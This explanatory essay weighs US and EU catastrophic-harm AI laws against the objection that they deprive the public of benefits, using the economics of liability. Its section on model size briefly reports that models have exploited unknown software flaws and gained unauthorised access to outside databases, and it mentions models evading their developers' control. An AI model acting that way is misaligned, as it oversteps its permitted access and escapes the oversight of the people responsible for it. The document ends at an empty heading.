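# Catastrophic-harm rules for AI and the objection that they could cost the public more than they protect

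## Laws against catastrophic AI harm and the objection to them

Several American states and the European Union have passed laws that aim to keep the largest artificial-intelligence models from contributing to disasters. The rules in these laws, called catastrophic-harm provisions, are triggered by the risk of very large harm. They may require precautions, make a company pay for harm, or allow a model's release to be stopped. They apply mainly to developers, the companies that train the models, and much less to the firms and people who build on a model or use it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). American legislators set similar thresholds for catastrophic harm, at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*,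 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The European Union also counts disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

The public-cost objection to catastrophic-harm provisions is that they do more harm than they prevent, because they deprive the public of large benefits. For example, a model that could help an attacker build a weapon may also help a laboratory find a drug. If a rule deters or delays that model, people may die whom the drug would have saved.

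### What such a provision looks like

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a typical case. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

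The definition is narrow. It would not cover a model that gave slightly bad medical advice to millions of people and killed far more than 50 of them in separate incidents, or one that told a poisoner what he could have read in a library. The duties are also modest. Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan that they design themselves, and report serious incidents to the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this "a very light-touch approach" in its analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), and noted that amendments had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

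The act applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies meet both thresholds.

Legislators have several reasons for regulating so few models. Progress in AI has come mostly from using more resources for training, so the models trained with the most computation tend to have the newest abilities. The committee also considered how much a model adds to existing dangers. A search engine can lead someone to a page about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could pull scattered information together and guide that person through making one. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening small firms. Computation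 is a convenient criterion because a developer can work out before training begins whether the law will apply.

Size is still not a reliable measure of a model's danger. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that the bill might curtail innovation that serves the public good. The legislature accepted part of his argument in SB 53, where it found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. Meanwhile, the evidence about large models has grown stronger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is implementing the act, reports that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents are serious, but they fall far short of 50 deaths.

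### The objection in five claims

In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Kohler (2024) saw a question behind the fight over SB 1047 that the two sides seldom raised openly: whether society should bear some catastrophic risk itself for the sake of AI's possible benefits. Someone who answers yes on the public's behalf, and therefore opposes a particular provision, needs all of the following to be true.

1. The rule raises a developer's costs or its legal risk.
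2. The developer responds by delaying, restricting or withholding a model.
3. The public loses benefits that it would have had from that model.
4. No equivalent model fills the gap.
5. The loss exceeds the harm that the rule prevents.

Each claim can be false even if the ones above it are true. For example, a developer might have a new model that is good at proposing antibiotics and, for much the same reasons, at explaining how to grow dangerous bacteria. A rule requiring the developer to publish a safety plan may cost it almost nothing, since the California legislature found that the major developers already published such plans voluntarily. If the rule does cost something, the developer may pay and release the model without delay because the revenue is much larger than the expense. It may restrict only the answers about growing bacteria, so the public loses little. Or it may withhold the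 whole model, and a rival may release an equally good one three months later. The public then loses three months of use, which may still be a large loss if the model would have saved lives in that time. Even a large loss that nobody makes up for can be smaller than the harm from the disaster the rule prevented.

SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under a prohibition like that, the developer must withhold the model, so the objection needs no separate argument that it will. When a law instead requires developers to publish documents, the claim that this burden will lead them to withhold a model is the part of the objection that most needs evidence.

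The strength of both the objection and the case for the rule depends on how likely the harm in question is and how large it would be. The objection rests on five claims. If each of the first four has an even chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that the public loses anything is one in sixteen. A one-in-sixteen chance of losing a major medicine is still serious, so the number of claims is not enough reason to dismiss the objection. The case for the rule also rests on several claims: the rule must change what developers do, the change must make a disaster less likely, and the disaster must have been a real prospect to begin with.

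### Who pays, and what that does to behaviour

Much of the dispute depends on a few ideas from the economics of accident law. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a shopkeeper can buy a doormat for $100 a year, and the mat cuts the yearly chance that a customer slips and suffers a $10,000 injury from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The mat saves $200 a year in expected injuries, which is more than it costs, so reasonable care includes it, and a shopkeeper without one pays for the injury if a customer slips. An attendant at the door would remove the last 1 per cent, but would cost $500 a year and save only $100. Reasonable care therefore doesn't include the attendant, and a shopkeeper who has the mat owes nothing if a customer still slips.

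Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay for it, no matter how careful they were. The law reserves this rule mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. A demolition crew that cracks a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage even if it set the charges carefully.

In theory, strict liability and negligence lead to the same precautions. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field by an economist at Harvard Law School, writes the cost of care as *x*, the probability of an accident as *p(x)* and the harm as *h*. Society does best when the sum *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. A strictly liable party bears the whole sum and so minimises it. A party facing a negligence rule takes the same care because that is the cheapest way to escape liability. The rules differ in how much of the activity people undertake. Under negligence,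 a driver who is careful enough to avoid liability has no reason to count the accidents that careful driving still causes, and so drives too much. Shavell mentions research and development as another kind of conduct that courts find hard to fit into a standard of care. Releasing an AI model raises a similar difficulty, because a court that can assess whether the developer tested the model properly will still struggle to assess whether the model was needed.

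Strict liability also encourages precautions that nobody can observe. Shavell (2018) gives the example of texting while driving. Under a negligence rule, drivers may text because they expect that no one could prove it, but if they must pay for any crash, they have a reason not to.

An external harm is a loss to people other than the firm and its customers, which the firm does not pay for unless the law makes it. A neighbour's bonfire that ruins someone else's washing is an everyday example. An external benefit is a gain to people who do not pay for it. A flu vaccination, for instance, also protects the vaccinated person's colleagues, who pay nothing towards it. Wildfire forecasting, which the California legislature listed among the benefits of AI, could have the same effect if a fire service buys the model and it helps households that are not the developer's customers get out in time.

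Overdeterrence occurs when a rule leads someone to give up an activity whose total benefits exceed its total harms. A town probably makes this mistake if it closes its sledging hill to every child for fear of one lawsuit. Underdeterrence is the opposite mistake, as when a landlord leaves loose tiles on a roof because the strangers they hit could never prove which roof they came from.

Strict liability can produce good or bad results, and a hypothetical case shows a bad one. Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 million and bring $100 million in benefits to people who pay nothing for it, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $40 billion disaster. The expected external harm is $40 million, so releasing the model is worth $70 million to society ($10 million plus $100 million, minus $40 million), leaving aside its customers' own gains. A strictly liable developer, however, would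 compare its $10 million profit with $40 million in expected damages and withhold the model, which is an example of overdeterrence.

If the benefit to outsiders falls to $20 million, release costs society $10 million on balance. A developer that pays for none of the harm still goes ahead, which is underdeterrence. Strict liability would rightly have stopped the release. The developer's accounts look the same in both cases, because the only difference is a benefit for which nobody pays the developer.

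In Shavell's model, a strictly liable firm chooses the right amount of its activity, but the model assumes that the firm receives the whole benefit. The public-cost objection applies when that assumption fails. If frontier models produce large benefits for others, a firm that must pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit will do too little of the activity. The size of those benefits is a factual question that theory cannot settle.

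Legal error can also overdeter firms. Shavell notes that if courts misjudge how careful firms were, firms may take excessive care to avoid a wrongful finding. He adds that a polluting firm that had to pay for every cancer in its area, including those with other causes, might abandon worthwhile production. A phrase such as "materially contribute" in an AI statute could have a similar effect if judges read it loosely and awarded damages under it.

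The judgment-proof problem works in the opposite direction: a firm cannot pay more than it owns, so losses beyond its assets do not affect its choices. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes a person with $30,000 who faces $100,000 in liability and behaves exactly as if the liability were $30,000. An uninsured driver with modest savings is in that position, as is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. If the developer in the invented case owns $5 billion, the disaster can cost it only $5 billion, so its expected payment falls to $5 million and it releases the model whether outsiders stand to gain $100 million or $20 million. Shavell lists safety regulation among the remedies because it works before the harm and does not depend on the firm's ability to pay afterwards. This is an economic reason to impose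 duties in advance, as SB 53 does, when the possible harm runs to billions of dollars.

### Victims with names, and losses without them

If a model helps someone poison a reservoir, the victims can be identified and their families can sue. But if a developer shelves a model that would have led to a new antibiotic two years sooner, doctors will attribute the deaths of patients it could have saved to infection. Nobody will connect those deaths to the developer's decision, because that would require knowing what the model would have found, whom it would have helped, and when.

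The law also makes harm from AI easier to see than benefits lost when a model is delayed or dropped. Shavell points out that liability uses victims' knowledge of how they were harmed. A patient whose cure never arrived has no such knowledge and no one to sue. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and from January 2027 a state office must publish a yearly summary. No developer has to report a model that it delayed or dropped, so an official who wanted to compare the harms with the lost benefits would find reports only on safety incidents.

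The people a safeguard protects are also anonymous, so the unseen losses are not all on one side. When a developer closes off a route to a weapon and no attack follows, no one can identify the commuters who might otherwise have been killed. After an accident, visible victims strengthen the case for strict rules, but before the first catastrophe, the commuters those rules might save are as hard to picture as the patients they might harm.

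Developers happen to share the patients' interest in releasing a model, since withholding it loses them revenue, and they have the money to object. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, according to Kohler. But the public-cost objection rests mostly on benefits that companies can't charge for, so they have little commercial reason to defend them.

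## What each law makes a developer do

A rule deprives the public of a model only if it changes what a developer does. To judge the objection that these rules could harm the public more than they protect it, we therefore start with the wording of the duties they impose.

The duties come in four kinds. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish documents or report incidents. Audit rules require it to let an outside checker examine its work. A duty of care requires it to take reasonable precautions, usually with fines or liability if it doesn't. A power to stop blocks a model's release or use, through either a ban in the law or an order from an official or a judge.

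One law may contain several kinds of rule. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, contained all four, while its successor, SB 53, consists almost entirely of disclosure rules. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows SB 53 closely. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill (H.R. 9925), combines disclosure, audits and a power to stop. So does the AEGIS Act, a draft that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated among lawmakers. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act mainly requires developers to assess and reduce risk.

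| Law or bill | Who it covers | Harm that counts | Main duties | On breach | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous crimes, or comparable harm | Reasonable care, ability to shut down, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%; damages; injunctions | Vetoed September 2024 |
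| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and on incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with faster incident reports and a registration | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
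| Article 55, AI Act (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society; no fixed number | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Three tiers above 10^26 operations, by revenue and AI spending | As SB 53, with help towards cyber weapons added | Framework, audit, licensed verifier for the largest; obey emergency orders | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order | Not enacted |
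| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | Frontier developers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes | Test, publish, accept outside evaluation | A judge may suspend the model | Draft |

The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Reports in November described a reworking of the bill, so the text that comes to a vote may differ from July's. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the next Congress.

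The election result matters for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Both federal texts would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and Democrats have largely resisted such clauses, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. If a federal law did replace the state ones, its added burden would be the difference between the new duties and the old. Counting all the new duties would overstate that burden, because developers already had some of them under state law.

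### Disclosure

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). According to the text reproduced by AGORA, a large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including the level of ability at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards that would then apply, and the decision to release. The act lets the developer choose its approach. For example, the developer must explain its approach to using outside evaluators, but it does not have to hire any. The act sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model from release.

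The framework binds the developer that wrote it. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that can guide a beginner through making nerve gas until filters block those answers. If it then releases such a model without the filters, it has broken its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. But it could instead weaken the promise before the release, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act may change what developers promise, and could encourage vaguer promises, but a $1 million fine is unlikely to stop a company from releasing a model worth billions.

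The effect on release timing should also be small. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish its report faces no fine under that clause.

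Enforcement may be weak, which would reduce both the law's cost to developers and its usefulness to the public. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The act does protect employees who report dangers. However, legislators limited some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If thieves copied a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the developer would not have to report the theft as such unless it led to death or injury.

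New York nearly adopted a much stricter law. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced it, and her compromise with the bill's sponsor replaced much of the wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

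The amending bill, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with one that no longer bans deploying a model when the risk is unreasonable. Objections to RAISE based on that ban therefore apply to an earlier bill.

Under the final act, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licensing requirement, but filing is closer to registering a company than to seeking approval for a drug. The statement mainly lists the developer's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people, and the act gives the office that receives it no express power to refuse it because a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. The office may add reporting requirements by regulation. Developers must also report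 critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and share the office's running costs.

A member of the public cannot sue a developer for breaking either state's disclosure rules. But both acts leave other law in place, so a victim's lawyer might use a developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence in an ordinary negligence case, where damages could far exceed $1 million. The risk of such suits is a stronger basis than the fines for objecting that disclosure laws keep models off the market, but an objector would still need evidence that developers fear being sued enough to hold a model back.

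### Audits

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which SB 1047 would have required in California from 2026. A developer has to pay for the audit, spend staff time on it and reveal some confidential information, but it doesn't have to wait for a yearly audit before releasing a finished model. The audit is most likely to affect whether the developer follows its own safety plan, because an outsider will check.

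The FRONTIER Act would require two levels of checking, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A large developer, defined as one that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

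Verification under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would constrain a developer's choices more than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, a developer can reduce its chance of a breach by promising little, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. Verifiers would assess whether a model's safeguards are adequate for its anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. They could see unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. They could not forbid a release themselves, but a developer that expected a referral might postpone the release and improve its safeguards first.

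The penalties are also much higher, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day breach could cost a developer $30 million, thirty times California's maximum for one violation.

Anthropic's draft also relies on outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have the same 72 hours to report it.

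### Care and liability

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) shows how a duty of care would work in practice. Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol with a testing procedure, and be able to carry out a full shutdown. The shutdown covered training, the model and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.

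These duties could change how long a developer tests a model, which answers it blocks, and whether it lets outsiders download the weights. If no affordable safeguard made the model reasonably safe, the developer would have to withhold it.

Legislators had already softened the bill before it reached Newsom. The March 2024 version would have created a state entity to oversee the development of these models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final text instead provided for a nine-member board to approve regulations. It also required developers to take reasonable care, whereas an earlier version had required them to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, which critics had read as close to a guarantee.

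The amendments also narrowed the penalties. In the final text, the large fine applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Without such harm or threat, the attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computation used in training for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million run. A court could also have awarded damages.

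SB 1047 also dealt with part of the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm ignores losses larger than its assets. If a developer had arranged its companies to escape liability unreasonably, a court could have made the affiliated companies pay. That would not have helped if the whole group had too little money to cover the harm.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty but creates no new right to sue. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against theft. The European Commission enforces these duties with fines. A provider with €10 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to 3 per cent of that, or €300 million, which is enough to affect a decision about safeguards.

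The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped people sue by letting courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. An objection to European AI law that includes the cost of those lawsuits is out of date. Europeans still have their national liability laws and the EU's revised rules on defective products, which cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

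The CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act are proposed US federal laws on liability. The cost of such a law to a developer would depend mainly on who may sue and whether they must prove carelessness, but also on whether the developer or the business using the model pays. If a bank were solely liable for what its AI agent did with customers' money, the law might hardly affect the model's release, though the bank might buy fewer agents.

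Senators have also discussed a duty of care. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International. The talks later stalled over disagreements with Anthropic, according to *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*, in which the headline service Newsquawk summarizes reporting by Punchbowl. In that summary, the dispute is over whether the law should only require disclosure of risks or also give the Commerce Department continuing powers to seek injunctions. The bill's cost will be hard to estimate until the senators publish a text.

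### Powers to stop a model

SB 1047 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and from using it themselves for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. Developers decided for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable. They did not need official approval before a release, but the attorney general could challenge their judgement in court.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless a fresh finding supported renewal. Together, the two orders could keep a model from its users for 135 days without a renewal. The developer could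 ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer had met its conditions or the risk had passed.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before any halt took effect. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, so help with a nerve agent or a nuclear device would apparently not qualify. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

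Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could be off while its developer disputes the shutdown. Anthropic's draft would leave the model running while the government argues its case to a judge. Going to a judge first spares users an interruption if the government is wrong about the danger, but it leaves the public exposed for longer if the danger is real.

The European Commission can also request, under Article 93 of the AI Act, that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

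The American government has already interrupted access to frontier models without using any of these laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of export-control law. Anthropic could not limit Fable 5 to Americans, so it switched off access worldwide, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Access stopped on 12 June. A small group of vetted users regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and wider access began to return the next day.

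The episode shows that an order aimed at some users can cause all users to lose access to a model. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the order and other federal steps amount to a licensing regime, even though a 2 June executive order had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

The federal bills' new power to stop a model may replace a less predictable one, which complicates the case against them. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending models. It is unclear whether either clause would have prevented the June shutdown, because the Commerce Department relied on export law and formally restricted only foreign users.

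### Charging a disclosure law with the cost of a licence

The usual mistake in using the objection is to blame a law that requires only documents for the delays of a licensing system, under which no model may be released until an official approves it. Suppose a new medical model would save ten lives a day and no other model could do the work. If a licensing system took 180 days to approve it, 1,800 people would die whom the model could have saved. If SB 53 delayed the release by two days while staff finished a report, the number would be 20. Attributing all 1,800 deaths to SB 53 would overstate its harm by a factor of 90. If the developer would have published the same report anyway, SB 53 would cause no additional deaths.

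The power to stop a model has to be assessed separately, because officials may rarely use it. A 45-day emergency order against the same model would lead to 450 deaths if the alarm proved false. If the chance of such an order were one in a hundred, the expected loss would be 4.5 lives, less than the loss from a two-day paperwork delay that was certain to happen. The expected loss would be higher if developers held back models for fear of an order, or if false alarms were much more likely. An objector to the FRONTIER Act therefore has to estimate how often the Secretary would act, how long an order could last, and how developers would behave in anticipation.

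Disclosure laws might lead to licensing later, but the drawbacks of a later law count against SB 53 only to the extent that SB 53 makes that law more likely. California and New York have so far moved the other way, since both dropped a ban on release and enacted disclosure duties instead. The FRONTIER Act would move towards stricter control by adding a federal stop power to duties much like SB 53's. Calling that bill a transparency law would be misleading, because it would leave out the only provision that could take a working model away from the public overnight.

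## Who makes the objection and how supporters of the laws reply

Opponents of catastrophic-harm provisions have predicted slower innovation in general, deaths from delayed medicine, weaker defences against attackers and foreign rivals, and a delay to a technology that could end most disease. Assessing an objection requires knowing which of these losses the objector expects, because the predictions depend on different facts and evidence against one may not weaken another. Most of the arguments date from the 2024 debate over SB 1047, and some concern wording that legislators changed before the final vote.

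### Slower innovation

Newsom's veto message is the best-known statement of the general version, though only part of it is a public-cost objection. In that part, Newsom (2024) complained that SB 1047 regulated too much by applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a dangerous setting. If a recipe assistant and a program that helps run a power grid were built on the same large model, both would depend on a regulated model. Newsom also warned that small models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Those warnings imply that the bill regulated too little, and someone who accepts only the one about small models should want a wider law.

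Newsom also agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that the state must adopt safety protocols, and he wanted those rules to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Opponents who cite the veto against every catastrophic-harm provision leave out these statements. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later.

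The industry's letters explain in more detail how a rule might slow innovation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) told Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, that start-ups would have to hire expensive outside lawyers, while large companies already had their own. At that stage the bill required developers to describe a model's possible harms under penalty of perjury. The firm expected lawyers to recommend listing every conceivable risk, which would make the documents less informative.

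It also argued that the bill would soon cover smaller companies. The computation used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, so a developer whose largest model used a tenth of the limit could reach it in about 20 months. The bill exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, but a16z called this exemption largely meaningless because many start-ups had raised more than that. The comparison is weak because a start-up that raises $150 million and trains three models for $40 million each has no model above the threshold.

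OpenAI (2024) warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. But it used most of its letter to argue that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the risk of chemical or biological weapons is a matter of national security and separate state laws would conflict. A federal law with the same duties would have met much of that objection without reducing the burden on developers.

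The general version of the objection holds only if the rule noticeably slows useful work, other developers do not make up for it, and people outside the regulated firms lose as a result. A start-up's legal bill falls first on its investors, so the public loses only if the start-up drops or delays something that nobody else supplies.

Four professors replied in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) that SB 1047 was already a "bare minimum". They pointed out that the bill required no licence, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly liable for a catastrophe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil defends strict liability. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are pioneers of the methods behind today's models, Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard, and Stuart Russell teaches computer science at Berkeley. Bengio (2024) also called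 the compliance requirements light in a reply to Fei-Fei Li, a fellow AI researcher who opposed the bill.

The professors thought it absurd to expect large companies to abandon California, the world's fifth-largest economy, to avoid safety tests. They wrote that moving headquarters would not help because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. a16z read the bill differently and found no clause limiting it to such developers. Even if the professors were right about relocation, companies could keep their offices in California and still not release models there, as a warning quoted by OpenAI said they might.

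A company that thinks a disaster is impossible still has a reason to object to the laws, because it has to pay for the tests, the records and the auditor even if it never expects to pay for any harm. So the professors were wrong to argue that companies should not mind being accountable for the risks if those risks were science fiction.

### Promises the companies had already made

Supporters answered the complaint about cost mainly by pointing to the companies' own promises. Senator Scott Wiener (2024) told a16z and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, that the large laboratories had already publicly committed to the safety tests his bill, SB 1047, required. OpenAI's letter partly supports him. The company acknowledged making voluntary commitments to the White House and said that the commitments in a later executive order reinforced its existing practices. Wiener's office said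 SB 1047 "codifies commitments" from the largest companies, and later defended SB 53 in the same way.

If a company would have run the same tests without the law, the law neither causes delay nor prevents harm. Supporters therefore cannot claim both that the duties impose no burden because they change nothing and that they will prevent disasters.

Wiener answered that voluntary commitments may change when a company gets new leaders or faces more competition. Suppose a developer has promised six weeks of testing, and a rival announces a launch for next Monday. The developer might skip the tests if no law requires them. If a law does, its users have to wait six weeks. The delay and the protection both arise in cases where the company would otherwise have broken its promise, so an estimate of either has to start with how often that would happen.

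The promises also covered less than the bill. A company that had promised to test its models had not agreed to pay 10 per cent of its computing costs if it failed, or to let a court order a shutdown. Wiener's reply answers an objection to the cost of testing but does much less to address a developer's fear of the penalties.

### Deaths from delay

Marc Andreessen, a16z's co-founder, made the most absolute version of the medical objection before Wiener introduced SB 1047. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He described deaths as "a form of murder" if an AI system could have stopped them but was prevented from existing, and he listed car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix.

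Andreessen's claim that any delay to AI causes deaths is false. Delaying a model that writes advertising slogans kills no one, and delaying one that would have helped a poisoner saves lives. His charge of murder is also too broad. When a drug company runs out of money and cancels a promising treatment, patients die who might have lived, but few people would call its directors murderers. If failing to provide a cure were murder, releasing a model that then helped an attacker kill people would be at least as bad, so Andreessen's standard would also condemn careless releases.

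In his manifesto, Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its value. At that rate, a developer that gains $1 billion from a model creates $49 billion for everyone else. This would support the objection, because a developer deciding whether to release a model would ignore almost all of the good it did. But "everyone else" includes paying customers, who gain when a product is worth more to them than its price. The external benefit excludes their gains, so it is less than 98 per cent of the value, by an amount we can't work out from Nordhaus's figure. We also can't infer what a particular model would contribute from an average over past technologies.

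John Bailey of AEI made a more careful argument after the veto. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, Bailey (2024) wrote that slowing AI because of hypothetical risks does harm, "in some cases measured in lost lives", by holding back drug discovery and the treatment of rare diseases. He accepted that the most advanced models raise legitimate concerns and wanted more safety research, but he objected that SB 1047 ignored the trade-off. His short article doesn't estimate how long the bill would have delayed a treatment or how many patients the delay would have harmed.

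Bailey is right about a given law only if medical researchers need a model that the law covers, the law holds that model back, and patients get their treatment later as a result. Suppose a laboratory gets a new model in September instead of March. Patients may get their treatment six months later if the laboratory would have started a clinical trial six months earlier with the model, but the delay doesn't affect them if the trial had to wait until October anyway for a factory to make the drug.

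Bailey also compared the bill's liability rules to penalising car makers for accidents. Car makers do pay for some accidents, such as those caused by defective brakes, but usually not when a drunk driver crashes a car that works properly. The comparison doesn't settle which case a model resembles when it helps someone make a nerve agent. If the developer could easily have blocked the answer, the model seems more like the car with defective brakes.

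In a reply to the manifesto, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. It also asked about the lives that AI could end. The first question is misplaced because these laws apply to general-purpose models, so a rule written with weapons in mind can also delay a model that a chemist uses for research. The second question is fair, but the number of lives AI could end is unknown, and so is the number Andreessen says would be lost by slowing it.

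### Weaker defences and foreign rivals

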